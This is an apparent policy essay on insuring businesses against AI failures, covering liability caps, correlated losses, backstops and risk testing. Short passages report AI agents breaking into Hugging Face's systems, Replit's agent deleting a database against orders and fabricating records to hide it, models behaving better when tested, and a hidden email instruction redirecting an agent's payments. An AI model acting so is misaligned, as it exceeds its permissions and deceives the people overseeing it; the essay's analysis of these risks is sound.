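A firm without AI insurance usually cannot recover all its losses from the company that built the model, because their contract caps that company's liability. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve* (The Intelligence Council, 2026) says that every major AI vendor has such a cap.

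Suppose a small tax-preparation firm pays a developer $5,000 a year for an AI system that fills in its customers' returns. The developer updates the model, which then misreads one box on a common form. Before anyone notices, 400 customers each owe a $500 penalty, and they sue the firm and win $200,000. The table shows who pays, depending on the firm's assets and on whether it has AI insurance with a $10,000 retention.

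| Tax firm | Developer | Insurer | Firm | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with $1 million of assets | $5,000 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 |
| Uninsured, with $50,000 of assets | $5,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $145,000 |
| Insured | $5,000 | $185,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

The developer pays 2.5% of the loss in every case, although it was the only party that could have tested the update before its release. The firm's owners can lose no more than its assets, so if the firm is small, most of the loss falls on people who may not have known that it used AI. These numbers are invented, and a firm that spends more on AI can recover more. But the cap depends on the price of the software, which may have little to do with how much harm it can cause.

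The largest exception to the caps is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers who follow their usage rules against claims that a model's output infringes someone's rights. The promise does not cover injury, defamation, discrimination or fraud. Developers have a reasonable argument for the caps, since they cannot see how each customer uses a model and a $5,000 subscription could not pay for unlimited liability. CSIS says that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few developers to choose from.

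A cap generally binds only the customer that agreed to it, so people outside the contract can still sue the developer. Someone physically injured by a faulty AI system may have a reasonable case. The tax firm's customers would have a harder time, because US courts often reject negligence claims from people who had no contract with the defendant and lost only money. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It asked OpenAI for full logs of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for security work, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS described the dispute.

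A contractor's clients can also end up bearing the loss. Gallagher warns that many public agencies and owners of construction projects still assume that a standard general liability policy gives them broad protection against injury and damage. A contractor can appear to meet these clients' insurance requirements with a policy that excludes AI. If part of a school then collapses because of a faulty AI-assisted calculation and the contractor cannot pay, the injured pupils' families are likely to sue the school district.

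### How developers pay for their own losses

Developers have trouble buying enough insurance too. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged by the broker Aon. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and, according to CSIS, paid from its own funds. A policy like OpenAI's would have covered at most a fifth of that. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model developers, meaning they were not willing to put enough capital at risk.

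Anthropic has reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements. Both companies have reportedly explored setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive can set money aside for claims and buy reinsurance, which some insurers sell only to other insurers. But the money a parent puts into its captive is still the parent's, so a captive without reinsurance transfers no risk.

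It may not matter much for safety that developers are underinsured. A company that expects to pay a $1.5 billion settlement itself has a strong reason to avoid another, and insurance would weaken that reason unless the insurer could price the risk well. The caps on liability to customers are probably a bigger problem, because they reduce what even a rich developer has to pay for a mistake, and no insurer has to pay the difference. Developers still have other reasons to avoid mistakes, since a tax firm that has just lost $195,000 will probably change supplier.

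### One faulty update at 10,000 firms

The update would probably affect other firms besides the tax firm. Suppose 10,000 insured firms use the same model, and each suffers a $200,000 loss. Insurers then owe about $2 billion at once, before retentions. Under the same contract terms, the developer owes at most $50 million.

If a bad update to a shared AI model has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cost insurers $2 billion, they would lose $40 million a year on average. But the whole loss would fall in a single year, as it could with cyber policies for firms that all depend on one cloud provider. If 10,000 insured firms each paid an annual premium of $8,000, twice their expected loss, insurers would need 25 years of premiums to pay for one bad update.

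Pooling does not reduce the $2 billion. Selling policies to another 10,000 users of the same model would double it. If ten insurers split the original customers equally, each would owe $200 million in the same year, and they might all have the same reinsurers.

A bad update would cost less if the firms used different models. If three developers each served a third of the firms, one bad update would cost about $670 million, though such updates might happen three times as often. Trout and colleagues report that three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) account for over 80% of business use, which limits how far an insurer can spread its customers across developers.

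A fault could spread through a model update. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change about a week later because the model had become so flattering that it could reinforce users' delusions. An update that made a model misread tax forms could do a lot of damage in a week during filing season.

Trout and colleagues point out that most companies that build software on these models keep a second developer's model as a backup. This should help if a model stops working altogether, but it would not have helped the tax firms, whose software kept producing returns that looked normal. AI mistakes of this kind could be worse for insurers than an outage, because nobody knows to switch to the backup.

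Cyber insurers already face worldwide losses from a single software update, as in NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage. Insurers of AI have the same problem, with fewer suppliers and almost no history of losses. CSIS argues that AI differs from cyber because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, but those two events are strong evidence against this.

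### Proposals for the largest losses

Insurers can protect themselves by excluding failures of the model developer. Trout and colleagues recommend this for losses that insurers cannot yet handle, and say that insurers already rely on such exclusions and on limits in the tens of millions of dollars. The exclusion makes AI insurance safer to sell, but it would leave each tax firm to bear the loss as if it were uninsured. To apply the exclusion, an insurer would need logs showing that the update caused the error, and not the firm's own instructions to the model.

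A second proposal is a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. It is modeled on US nuclear power, where each operator buys private insurance and all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Trout and colleagues sketch an AI version. According to CSIS, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million under their plan, and a shared fund would pay losses above that, up to the low tens of billions.

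Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, which gives them a reason to inspect one another, and they have the technical knowledge to do it well. But there are few AI developers to share the cost. Split equally, a $20 billion loss would be $200 million each for a hundred nuclear reactors but $4 billion each for five AI developers. The developers are also direct competitors and would be reluctant to let one another examine unreleased models.

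The government would pay for losses that exceed the shared fund. The US government made such a promise for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, after insurers withdrew cover following the September 11 attacks. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI but not to activate it until better data on losses is available. The law would have to define exactly what counts as an AI catastrophe, or insurers and policyholders could spend years arguing over it, as they did over whether NotPetya was an act of war.

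The main objection to a government backstop is that it can make those it protects less careful. CSIS cites evidence from a report by Trout and colleagues that the terrorism insurance programme works as a subsidy and has created moral hazard. Leung and colleagues compared six options, including mutuals, reinsurance pools and catastrophe bonds, for handling failures that affect many firms at once, and rated a government backstop worst for moral hazard. The problem could be more serious for AI than for terrorism, because developers can do much more to reduce the risk, for example by testing their models, than owners of office towers can do to stop terrorists.

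A government backstop for AI losses is valuable to the companies it protects even in years when it pays nothing. If there is a 1% chance each year that the government will have to pay $30 billion, the backstop is worth about $300 million a year to those companies. If they pay no premium for it, AI looks cheaper to them than it is. CSIS overlooks this when it replies that if AI losses turn out to be manageable, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing.

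The objection is weaker for losses so large that they would bankrupt the developer anyway. If a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt a company, it has no further financial reason to prevent a $200 billion one, so a public guarantee for the second $100 billion barely weakens its incentive to be careful. The greater concern is that insurers would have less reason to check for the worst accidents if the government paid for them. Nuclear operators have a government backstop, but a federal regulator also monitors them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, wants governments to require AI developers to carry liability insurance, partly so that insurers will examine them.

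Covering the $2 billion tax error would not require public money. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could absorb catastrophes of up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain, and NotPetya cost insurers about $3 billion without causing a crisis. The specialist AI insurers are too small to pay $2 billion alone, but they could with enough reinsurance. The argument for public money therefore depends on much larger disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and nobody can estimate their likelihood well.

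### Whether the gap blocks useful AI

CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". In its account, insurers used to make dangerous industries safer by setting conditions for cover, but with AI most are securing the right to refuse cover altogether. It argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is in effect forbidden. Its main example is from 2012, when the United States and its allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

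The example is weaker than it looks because hardly anyone requires AI insurance. A port can turn away an uninsured tanker, but a tax firm can use an AI system without cover. CSIS's concern applies best to firms whose clients or lenders read their policy endorsements. These would include some hospitals and large contractors.

There is some evidence that worry about AI's mistakes slows its use. In a survey that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders had deliberately slowed AI projects because of possible errors. But a manager may delay a chatbot because it gives wrong answers, whether or not an insurer would pay for them. Business spending on the leading AI models also grew by more than 300% in 2025, when few businesses had AI insurance. Most still had silent cover, so this growth is weak evidence of what would happen if insurers took that cover away.

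AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of GDP over ten years. AIUC sells AI insurance, and it made the estimate by adjusting one number in an International Monetary Fund forecast without having the Fund's full model. Even if the estimate is right, $200 billion is less than 1% of one year's GDP. CSIS's report received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the system of licensed AI inspectors the report recommends.

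Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that there will be a lasting gap in coverage. They wrote in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market should develop as it did for cyber. The new AI insurance products of late 2026 give this view some support. But many small firms still lack cyber insurance after more than 20 years, so even a successful AI insurance market could leave many of them without cover.

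The gap could also do some good, because a firm that loses silent cover may, like the large elevator firm, give up AI that does more harm than it is worth. Suppose a large accounting firm could save $60,000 a year with an AI tool that has a 2% annual chance of causing clients $4 million of losses, an average loss of $80,000 a year. If an exclusion led the firm to drop the tool, CSIS would count this as lost adoption, but everyone together would be better off.

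If the tool saved $150,000 a year, using it would be worthwhile on average. The partners might still refuse to risk $4 million of their own money, although they would gladly have paid an insurer $100,000 to take the risk. In that case the exclusion would have blocked a useful technology, as CSIS fears. A fall in AI use after the exclusions would therefore not settle the argument unless we also knew whether the abandoned projects were likely to lose money on average or were worthwhile but too risky for firms to take on uninsured.

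The case for welcoming the gap also assumes that firms know about it. According to Kenneally in Hinton, most companies do not know they have lost AI cover, and a firm that still believes it is insured will not take more care. Small firms with few assets have less reason to take care even if they know.

Even a well-informed firm can prevent only some of the losses. The tax firm can have an accountant check a sample of returns and can decide not to use AI for complicated ones, but it cannot inspect the developer's next update. An exclusion puts the loss from mistakes in how a firm uses AI on the firm itself, which can act to prevent them. But when the model itself is faulty, the exclusion and the liability cap together put most of the loss on firms and customers who can do very little about it. The developer could have caught the fault, but it owes each firm no more than a year's fees.

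## Whether AI insurers could measure and reduce risk

An AI policy gives the tax firm a reason to check its returns only if checking makes the policy cheaper or easier to get. The insurer therefore has to know whether the firm checks, and roughly how many errors checking prevents. For most of their history, cyber insurers were bad at finding out which precautions their customers took and how much those precautions helped.

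In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), law professor Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better. They predict that insurers will base premiums on a firm's size and industry. That may keep insurers solvent, but spending on safety wouldn't lower a firm's premiums.

Trout and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for avoiding this, in which insurers would test AI systems directly and share what they learn. The lead author works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and would gain if others adopted the plan. The co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, though they do not necessarily endorse every claim.

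### Data, questionnaires and safeguards

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurers lacked data on attacks, and they expect AI insurers to have similar trouble. US firms had to report thefts of personal data but few other attacks, so most early cyber policies covered only data breaches, and the surge in ransomware took insurers by surprise. The law also lets many AI incidents go unreported, and people may not realize that AI played a part. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide and may become common enough for insurers to price.

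Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that every new risk lacks a loss history. Insurers already know what a copyright lawsuit costs, and they can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a nuclear plant. Nuclear insurers also had very little data, yet their estimate of one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years turned out to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one in every 20,000. But nuclear insurers could send engineers to inspect every plant. An AI insurer might have thousands of customers who each pay a few thousand dollars, which may be too little to cover a similar inspection.

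The second problem is that questionnaires can miss security gaps. A firm can truthfully answer that it uses multifactor authentication and still have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. An insurer could send an expert to check, but a customer who dislikes the intrusion can go to a rival with a shorter questionnaire. Schwarcz and Wolff think that AI systems are even harder to assess and that most insurers lack the staff to do it.

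Underwriters may already be too optimistic about their policyholders. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of the Lloyd's market in which nearly half of underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The gap is only suggestive, because the surveys asked different people different questions, and a firm can manage a simple chatbot well without any system for governing agents.

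Trout and colleagues would keep the questionnaire but add four kinds of test. A benchmark would test the airline's chatbot on a standard set of questions, which would also allow comparison with other companies' systems. A performance evaluation would use questions the airline's own customers ask. In red-teaming, testers would try to trick the chatbot into promising a free flight or revealing another passenger's booking. If the airline used several AI agents together, chaos testing would feed false data to one to see whether the others caught the error.

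Some evidence suggests that such tests can separate careful firms from careless ones. Researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several developers' models of similar ability and age, and got very different results. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the developers' safeguards. An insurer could not have told how well those safeguards worked from a developer's description on a form.

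The third problem is that insurers may not know which safeguards to require. Schwarcz and Wolff see little consensus beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming. They cite an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies had no access controls for their AI systems. Before requiring access controls on this evidence, an insurer would need to know how many of the other companies also lacked them. If 95% did, the 97% figure would be almost no evidence that the controls work.

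Some proposed safeguards are specific enough for an insurer to check. Under the "rule of two", an agent may do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send information out or make important changes. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's agent reads email from strangers, opens clients' accounts and makes payments. A stranger could get the agent to pay him by hiding an instruction in an email. The firm could prevent this by having an employee make the payments. An insurer can verify this by checking the agent's permissions, without understanding the model. The rule is based on reasoning about how attacks work, not on claims data, and it would not have stopped the tax firm's model from misreading a box.

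Certification could spare each insurer from inventing its own list of safeguards. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks, which differ most in how specific they are. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (no relation to the ISO that drafts insurance forms), does not mention hallucinations and will probably change about every five years. AIUC-1, the standard AIUC uses for its own audits, prescribes specific safeguards against hallucinations and changes every quarter. Three of the report's authors work for AIUC. They disclose this and say other co-authors checked the comparison for fairness.

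Property insurers did something similar in 1894, when they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. Its mark became an informal condition of insurance, and building codes later required certified products. A certified toaster stays the same after it leaves the factory, but an audit of the airline's chatbot could be out of date the next day if the airline changes the chatbot's instructions.

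The two sides largely agree that, for now, insurers will have to exclude disasters that affect many firms at once, or limit coverage for them. Testing each customer's system would not help much if the customers all depend on the same model and it fails.

### Less liability or less harm

Schwarcz and Wolff mainly predict that insurers will reduce their customers' liability more than the risk itself. An airline's insurer might suggest a notice that the airline's chatbot can make mistakes. If courts gave the notice any weight, the airline would owe less, but the chatbot would give just as many wrong answers. After a serious error, the insurer might send a lawyer who discourages the airline's engineers from writing down what went wrong, as has happened after data breaches.

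Trout accepts much of this. He writes that a liability insurer can sometimes save more by paying for lawyers than for safety, and that only a change in the law can fix this. His model is workers' compensation. Once US states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, there was less to litigate, and insurers sent safety engineers. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but machinery and working conditions also changed in many other ways over those years, so insurers' work cannot explain the whole fall.

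Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all want laws that force companies to disclose more about AI failures. Trout thinks insurers could then do much of a regulator's work, at least for the worst risks. But Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have little effect even with better data, so they want the government itself to require audits and tests.

### From a test result to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a rough formula for the premium. The insurer multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability per use and by the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once, and divides the result by one minus its profit margin.

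The table applies the formula to two versions of the airline's chatbot. The numbers are invented, and the adjustments for design and industry are left at 1. One in 20 wrong promises leads to a claim, and each claim costs $1,000 including legal work.

| | Original chatbot | Improved chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund promises in 10,000 test questions | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong promises a year, from 1 million questions | 2,000 | 1,000 |
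| Claims a year | 100 | 50 |
| Expected cost of claims | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| With 20% added for the risk of many claims at once | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Premium, with a 20% margin | $150,000 | $75,000 |

If the improvement costs $40,000 a year, the insured airline makes it and comes out $35,000 ahead. If the premium were based on revenue, the airline would save nothing and probably wouldn't make the improvement. An uninsured airline would save $50,000 in claims, so it would also want the improvement, but only if it knew how often its chatbot was wrong. The test could make the airline more careful than it would have been without insurance, because it corrects a mistaken belief about the chatbot's error rate as well as the moral hazard.

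Trout argues that even crude pricing does some good, because a firm pays more when it does more of a risky activity. This holds only if the insurer measures that activity. If the airline moves all its customer service to the chatbot and its revenue stays the same, a premium based on revenue does not change. Trout and colleagues would charge by AI use, for example by the number of requests the airline sends to the model. Doubling the refund questions would then double the premium.

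An insurer that charged only for usage would still charge the same for both chatbots in the table. That might lead the airline to use AI less, but not to fix the errors. The insurer needs both the usage figure, which the model's developer already has, and the test result, which someone still has to produce.

### Where the calculation breaks

The least reliable number in the table is the share of wrong promises that lead to a claim. No test of the chatbot can measure it, because it depends on whether customers notice the error and complain. If the true share is one in 10, both premiums should be twice as high, but the premium for the improved chatbot should still be half that for the original. Tests are therefore a better guide to the size of a discount than to the premium itself.

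Test results also depend on chance. A chatbot that makes 20 errors in 10,000 questions could easily have a true error rate between about 12 and 31 per 10,000. On these assumptions, the right premium for the original chatbot could be from $90,000 to $230,000. The insurer can narrow the range by asking more questions, which costs little.

Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose an agent sends $1 million to the wrong account once in every 100,000 payments. A firm that makes 50,000 payments a year would lose an average of $500,000 a year, but 10,000 test payments would reveal no failure about nine times out of ten. Trout and colleagues want to use red-teaming to find out how bad the worst failures can be. If red-teamers make the agent lose $1 million, the insurer knows that such a loss is possible, but if they can't, it may only be because they didn't think of the right attack.

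One difficulty for the case for insurance is that tests measure small, frequent harm best, while in Trout's framework insurers have the most room to improve on rare, severe accidents.

AI systems also change before the policy is renewed. Suppose the airline's insurer repeats its test every quarter, and the day after one test the developer releases an update that raises the error rate tenfold, to 2%. The chatbot then answers 250,000 questions before the next test and makes 5,000 wrong promises. These lead to $250,000 of claims, more than the $150,000 premium for the whole year. The insurer could require a test before the airline switches to a new model, but developers withdraw old models, so the airline might not be able to wait for the result.

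The airline might also use the same model for something new, such as letting the chatbot issue refunds instead of only describing them. A test of the chatbot's answers would then no longer cover the main risk. Trout and colleagues propose that developers and cloud companies tell insurers which model version a firm uses, whether its safety filters are on and what actions its agents take. Insurers would then learn of the change quickly, with less work for the customer. The developers would have to agree to share the data, and their business customers might object.

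Even a recent test may not predict losses. Trout and colleagues note that a chatbot that refuses an improper request at first may give in by the tenth attempt, so a short test can make it look safer than it is. They hope several years of frequent audits will show which tests best predict claims. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI test scores with later insurance claims, so the link between them is still a reasonable guess.

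Insurers could not easily rely on past claims instead. AIUC estimates that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year. These estimates would mean that incidents per use fell by about 80% over the period. But the worst cases became more serious, going from a wrong answer about a refund to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer that relied on old claims could therefore charge too much for common errors and too little for severe ones. AIUC's data are public reports of very different kinds of incident, and Trout and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

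Some models can also recognise a test and may behave better during it, much as some Volkswagen diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests. This probably matters little for refund questions, where the model simply gets the rules wrong, but it matters more for an agent that might ignore its instructions. Replit's AI coding agent deleted a production database after its user had told it to make no changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records to cover up the loss. An insurer could replay real work so that the test is harder to recognise, or check the agent's logs after the policy starts.

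### What insurers already do

Insurers in other lines charge safer customers less. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. They give no such figure for AI in their discussion of pricing, although several co-authors work for insurers or brokers that would probably know of one.

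In the clearest of the few early examples of AI insurance that CSIS describes, Munich Re evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool itself before insuring the tool's performance. But Schwarcz and Wolff already accept that insurers can price narrow guarantees like this one. Checking whether a tool meets an agreed error rate is much simpler than predicting how many lawsuits a chatbot will cause.

Beazley's underwriters ask about AI governance as a condition of cover, but they still rely on a questionnaire. AIUC's audits and quarterly tests come closest to the full plan, though the evidence for them is mostly AIUC's own description of its product. It is unclear how many firms have failed the audit or how much less the safest customers pay.

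No AI insurer seems to have published claims data from 2025 or 2026 showing whether customers with better test results had fewer losses. There are so few policies and claims that the data may not exist yet. One modest but useful first result would be the number of applicants who had to fix something before they could buy a policy.

Trout and colleagues instead point to cyber insurers, some of which have much lower claims relative to premiums than others. The gap in this ratio between the best five and the worst five of the 20 largest insurer groups widened from 53 to 74 percentage points in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They take this as a sign that careful underwriting works. But five groups is a small sample, and ranking insurers by their results puts the lucky ones at the top. Evidence that the same insurers did best every year would be stronger, though they might have chosen safer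 customers.

A survey of German businesses found that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy. This is encouraging for insurers, but it does not show that insurance caused the difference, because insured firms may have been larger or had better security from the start.

### Whether generative AI meets the tests of insurability

The insurance industry's checklist for new risks is known as the Berliner criteria. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, applies it to generative AI. Five of the nine criteria are actuarial: whether losses happen at random, how large they can get, how large they are on average, how often they happen, and whether the insurer knows as much about the risk as the customer does. Two concern the market, covering whether premiums are adequate and limits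 are acceptable. The last two are whether the cover is legal and whether it is consistent with public policy.

In its summary of the report, the Geneva Association (2025) singles out three problems: the maximum possible loss, the average loss and unequal information. CSIS says that generative AI fails three of the report's criteria outright, but lists loss frequency as one of them in place of the average loss. It also says in one place that five more criteria are under strain and in another that all six others are. Whether the failed criterion is loss frequency or average loss matters because insurers can learn from large losses if they are common, but have little data on rare ones.

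A risk that fails a criterion may still be insurable. The Geneva Association's worst rating refers to traditional insurance models, and insurers can work around some of the problems. For example, a policy limit caps the possible loss on one customer, but it doesn't reduce unequal information, the problem testing is supposed to solve.

The Geneva Association also found that heavy users of generative AI, and firms that had already had a serious AI incident, tended to be more interested in insurance. Adverse selection would produce this pattern, but heavy users also have more to insure, and an insurer that can measure their use can charge them more.

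A single verdict on whether generative AI is insurable is probably too coarse to be useful. Leung and colleagues apply six similar criteria to separate threats and judge that the threats insurers expressly cover substantially meet all six. They treat an exclusion as a market decision, not proof that a risk is uninsurable. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) also argue for analysing AI liability in separate categories. A wrong refund promise and an AI-assisted biological attack both involve generative AI, but an insurer can test for the first, cap it and learn from thousands of examples.

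### What governments could require

Schwarcz and Wolff's strongest argument for mandatory incident reporting is how long the government took to require it for cyberattacks. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would collect data on attacks and spread good security practices. Congress did not pass a general reporting law for critical infrastructure until 2022. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that if the government had started collecting data twenty years earlier, everyone would know much more about which protections work.

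CSIS proposes an AI incident database at the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would have two tracks and be modeled on a confidential reporting system in aviation. CSIS calls this the cheapest of its proposals and the one the others depend on. Trout and colleagues also want a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, but would make disclosure of severe incidents compulsory. They doubt that developers will volunteer near misses that could hurt their reputation.

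Existing laws would not give insurers much of this data. California's 2025 law requires large AI companies to report on their risks and safeguards, but it isn't aimed at companies that only use AI, such as an airline with a chatbot. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but mostly to regulators, so insurers may not see them.

Insurers also can't set a price from a list of incidents alone. If 100 firms report that their chatbots misled customers, the insurer needs to know whether 1,000 firms use such chatbots or a million. It also needs to know what the errors cost, which public databases rarely record, and whether the firms had safeguards. A reporting law that left out this information would do little to help insurers set premiums.

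Licensed verifiers would address the unequal information more directly. Under the proposal that CSIS supports, governments would license independent organizations to check AI systems against a standard, and insurers could rely on the results. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five such organizations in a pilot, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not shield it completely.

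Developers would usually choose and pay their own verifier, so a verifier that failed too many systems would lose customers to a more lenient one. AI Frontiers prefers mandatory insurance, since an insurer that approves a dangerous system has to pay for the damage. But cyber insurers also had to pay for damage, and they still dropped questions to win customers when competition was strong. Letting the insurer choose the verifier might help, but the quality of the verifiers would still matter. Trout and colleagues report that the UK already has perhaps 500 firms offering AI assurance, few if any of which hold national accreditation.

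The third and simplest proposal is for insurers to report their AI business separately, as they already do for cyber. The figures would show whether firms are replacing the cover they lose and whether insurers are charging enough, but not which safeguards work. Cyber insurers had filed such reports for several years before ransomware surprised them.

Of the three proposals, incident reporting would probably help most, because verifiers and insurers both need to know which safeguards prevent losses. Both sides also support it. Wolff wrote that better disclosure could widen the range of AI risks that insurers can price and manage, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). She added that cyber insurers' advice had improved as data accumulated, a somewhat more hopeful view than in her 2025 articles with Schwarcz.

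### Whether exclusions help insurers learn

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that insurers' retreat could make AI safer, much as nervous cyber insurers helped make multifactor authentication standard. But cyber insurers had that influence because firms wanted their policies and the insurers could refuse to renew them. An insurer that excludes AI from every policy has no AI coverage to offer a firm in return for better safeguards.

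Exclusions could still help if they moved AI claims to specialists. Under silent cover, no team sees enough AI losses to become expert. Schwarcz and Wolff, and Trout and colleagues, both make this point. A specialist AI insurer would have more reason to find out which model a firm used and who checked the model's output.

How much specialists learn depends on how many firms buy their policies. Suppose 1,000 firms have 100 AI losses a year that their existing policies would cover. Under silent cover, insurers receive all 100 claims but may record most of them as ordinary negligence. If those insurers exclude AI and 5% of the firms buy AI policies, the specialists receive about five claims a year and need 20 years to see 100. If half the firms bought AI policies, the specialists would receive about 50 claims a year, and insurers might well learn more than they did under silent cover.

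The original insurers would learn little from the claims they refuse. Once an insurer has shown that AI was involved, it has no financial reason to find out whether the firm's safeguards failed. Many firms would not report the loss, and some that did would avoid mentioning AI. Trout and colleagues describe exclusions as a market exit with "no clear path to re-entry".

Insurers could collect better data without excluding anything. They could ask at renewal how a firm uses AI, and have claims staff record whether AI contributed to each loss and what checks the firm had in place. In the example, they would then have information on most of the 100 losses, though some firms would not know that an employee had used a chatbot. The extra questions would take time and might drive some customers to a rival that didn't ask, so insurers are more likely to collect this data if regulators require all of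 them to.
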